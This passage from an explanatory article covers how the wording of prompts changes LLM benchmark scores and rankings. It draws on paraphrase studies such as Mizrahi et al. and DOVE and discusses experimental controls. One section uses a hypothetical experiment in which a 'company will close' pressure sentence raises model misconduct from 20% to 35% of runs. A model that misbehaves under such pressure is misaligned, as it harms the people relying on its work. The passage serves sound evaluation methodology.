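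The study used ten tasks from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises such as finding a rhyme, and 29 from two selections of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 200 paraphrases of each instruction, and the study tested each of these paraphrases on 100 examples. For the other 14, people wrote 7 to 12 paraphrases after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them during training.

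The choice of paraphrase made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks. Model rankings under different paraphrases agreed strongly on only two tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another, but that pair was the most discordant of thousands of possible pairs.

The OpenAI models did better with the benchmark's original instruction than with the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of them, the average advantage was 21 points. So published scores may overstate how well models do when users word the instruction differently.

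Mizrahi and colleagues propose four scores, shown here for Falcon-7B on the rhyming task:

| Score | Definition | Falcon-7B | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | accuracy with the best paraphrase | 0.74 | an application with one fixed prompt |
| Average | mean accuracy over all paraphrases | 0.17 | reporting on a new model |
| Saturation | 1 − (maximum − average) | 0.43 | part of the combined score |
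| Combined | saturation × maximum | 0.32 | choosing a model for many uses |

The maximum is also useful for measuring capability, because it shows what the model can do with a suitable prompt, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the answers. But the best of 200 scores is partly due to luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new examples.

A model's combined score can fall because someone found a better prompt for it. If the model's average is 0.30, raising its maximum from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the combined score from 0.42 to 0.36. One excellent new paraphrase would hardly change an average over 200.

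For ordinary use, the average is the natural choice, ideally weighted toward the wordings that users write most often. Paraphrases from GPT-3.5 are not a sample of what users write.

Safety questions often depend on the worst prompt, since a hostile user can search for a wording that leads to harm. None of the four scores measures how a model does on its worst prompt. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, uses the maximum, average and combined scores and adds a minimum. That minimum is the lowest score any model gets with a given prompt, so it describes the prompt rather than the model. Cao and colleagues reported each model's worst score over a set of paraphrases, though an untested wording may do worse.

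Part of the variation in this study may come from grading, because the BIG-bench tasks required an exact match. The models are also small or old by current standards.

### Five parts of the prompt at once

Mizrahi and colleagues varied only the instruction. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five parts of multiple-choice prompts together: the option labels (6 versions), the separators between options (7), the order of the options (6), the phrasing (13), and whether the prompt included demonstrations (2). These combine to give 6,552 possible prompts per question. They tested open models with up to about 8 billion parameters on 7,800 questions and published 250 million outputs.

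To estimate the effect of one part, they average accuracy over all settings of the others. An invented case with two parts shows what such an average can hide:

| | Line breaks | Commas |
|---|---|---|
| Options labeled A, B, C | 70% | 60% |
| Options labeled 1, 2, 3 | 50% | 64% |
| Average | 60% | 62% |

Commas raise the score by two points on average, but they lower it by ten when the labels are letters and raise it by 14 when they are numbers. The average is the right figure for someone who doesn't know which labels a prompt will have, but someone who has already chosen letters needs the figure for letters.

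In the real data, the choice of phrasing alone moved Mistral-7B's average accuracy by up to 8 points. Picking the setting with the best average for each part of the prompt also gave better prompts than taking the best complete prompt tested so far, until the number of outputs reached tens of millions. This is probably because each average pools many prompts, so it is less noisy than a single prompt's score.

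The most extreme result, an accuracy range of 1% to 99% for OLMo on HellaSwag, may mostly reflect the model's preference for certain option positions. Habba and colleagues used the answer key to arrange the options, and one of their orders puts the correct answer first, which would expose such a preference.

### A pressure sentence with and without paraphrases

A paraphrase control is a set of equivalent rewordings of a prompt, run alongside an experiment to measure how much wording alone changes the result. It matters most when the experiment itself changes the prompt.

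Suppose a researcher wants to know whether pressure makes a model misbehave. One prompt describes a task, and another adds that the company will close unless results improve. Misconduct rises from 20% to 35% of runs. Suppose also that equivalent wordings of either prompt produce rates with a standard deviation of 10 points, a modest figure compared with the effect of firm names on Llama 3.3. If the researcher writes V separate wordings for each condition and runs them often enough to make sampling noise negligible, the standard error of the difference is

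$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{V} + \frac{10^2}{V}}$$

With one wording per condition, the standard error is about 14 points, so a 15-point increase could easily be due to the choice of wording. Using 20 wordings per condition reduces the standard error to about 3 points, making the increase nearly five times the standard error.

More runs of the same wording don't show whether the result holds for other wordings, just as more questions don't show whether a benchmark score holds for other templates. With 1,000 runs per condition, the usual standard error is only 2 points, but it applies only to those two exact prompts, while the researcher's claim is about pressure in general.

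Many researchers insert the pressure sentence into an existing prompt, so the two conditions share the rest of their wording. Much of the variation then cancels, so 14 points is too pessimistic. But a single pair of prompts can't show how much the sentence's effect varies from one scenario text to another. A better design is to write 20 versions of the scenario, run each with and without the sentence, and analyze the 20 differences. If those have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of their average is about 1.3 points. The pressure sentence also needs several wordings, because the effect might otherwise come from the word "close" alone.

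The bundling problem requires another control, a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. Suppose a sentence about the company's move to new offices raises misconduct from 20% to 30%. Then only 5 of the 15 points are specific to pressure, and the other 10 could come from the extra length or the distance between the instructions and the answer. Testing only paraphrases of the pressure sentence would not reveal this, because all of them make the prompt longer.

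### Cost and the choice of paraphrases

Testing more wordings doesn't have to mean more runs. With 100 runs per condition, using a single wording gives a standard error of about 15 points, including sampling noise. Running each of 20 separate wordings five times reduces that to about 7 points. The extra work is in writing and checking the wordings.

Benchmarks can use a similar approach. To estimate the average for OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen paraphrase and repeated the test 20 times. A single pass would give a rough estimate and cost about as much as an ordinary evaluation.

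Finding the best or worst prompt is more expensive. DOVE took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than \$25,000 to rent, and it covers only small models. A safety test of a large commercial model can't try every combination, so it has to search for bad wordings and may miss some.

It is harder to settle who decides which paraphrases are equivalent. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, one annotator checked all roughly 5,000 automatic paraphrases and accepted 90% for LMENTRY and 84% for BIG-bench. A second annotator checked 375 of them and agreed with the first in 95% of cases for LMENTRY and 92% for BIG-bench. Agreement corrected for chance was lower (0.77 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect), because two people who accept most paraphrases will often agree by chance.

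Including the paraphrases rejected in manual checking hardly changed how the models ranked on the maximum, average or combined score. Mizrahi and colleagues infer that such checking may be unnecessary. That is reasonable for these rankings but risky for measuring performance on the worst prompt. If 20 of 200 paraphrases garble the task, the lowest score will probably come from one of them and would be a poor measure of how the model handles valid requests.

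*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) relies on rules instead of annotators. It replaces words with synonyms and rearranges sentences in ways meant to preserve truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence is true. This leaves less to personal judgment, but sentences with the same truth conditions can still differ in ways that matter. A doctor might reasonably hear a different emphasis in "ninety of the 100 patients survived" than in "ten of the 100 patients died." Truth conditions also don't apply to instructions, which are neither true nor false.

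The standard also depends on the experiment. Paraphrases of a math problem only need to keep the same correct answer, while paraphrases of the pressure scenario must also keep the same facts and amount of pressure. Some disagreement will remain, but if the researchers publish the result for each wording, critics can easily check its effect by dropping the paraphrases they reject and recalculating.
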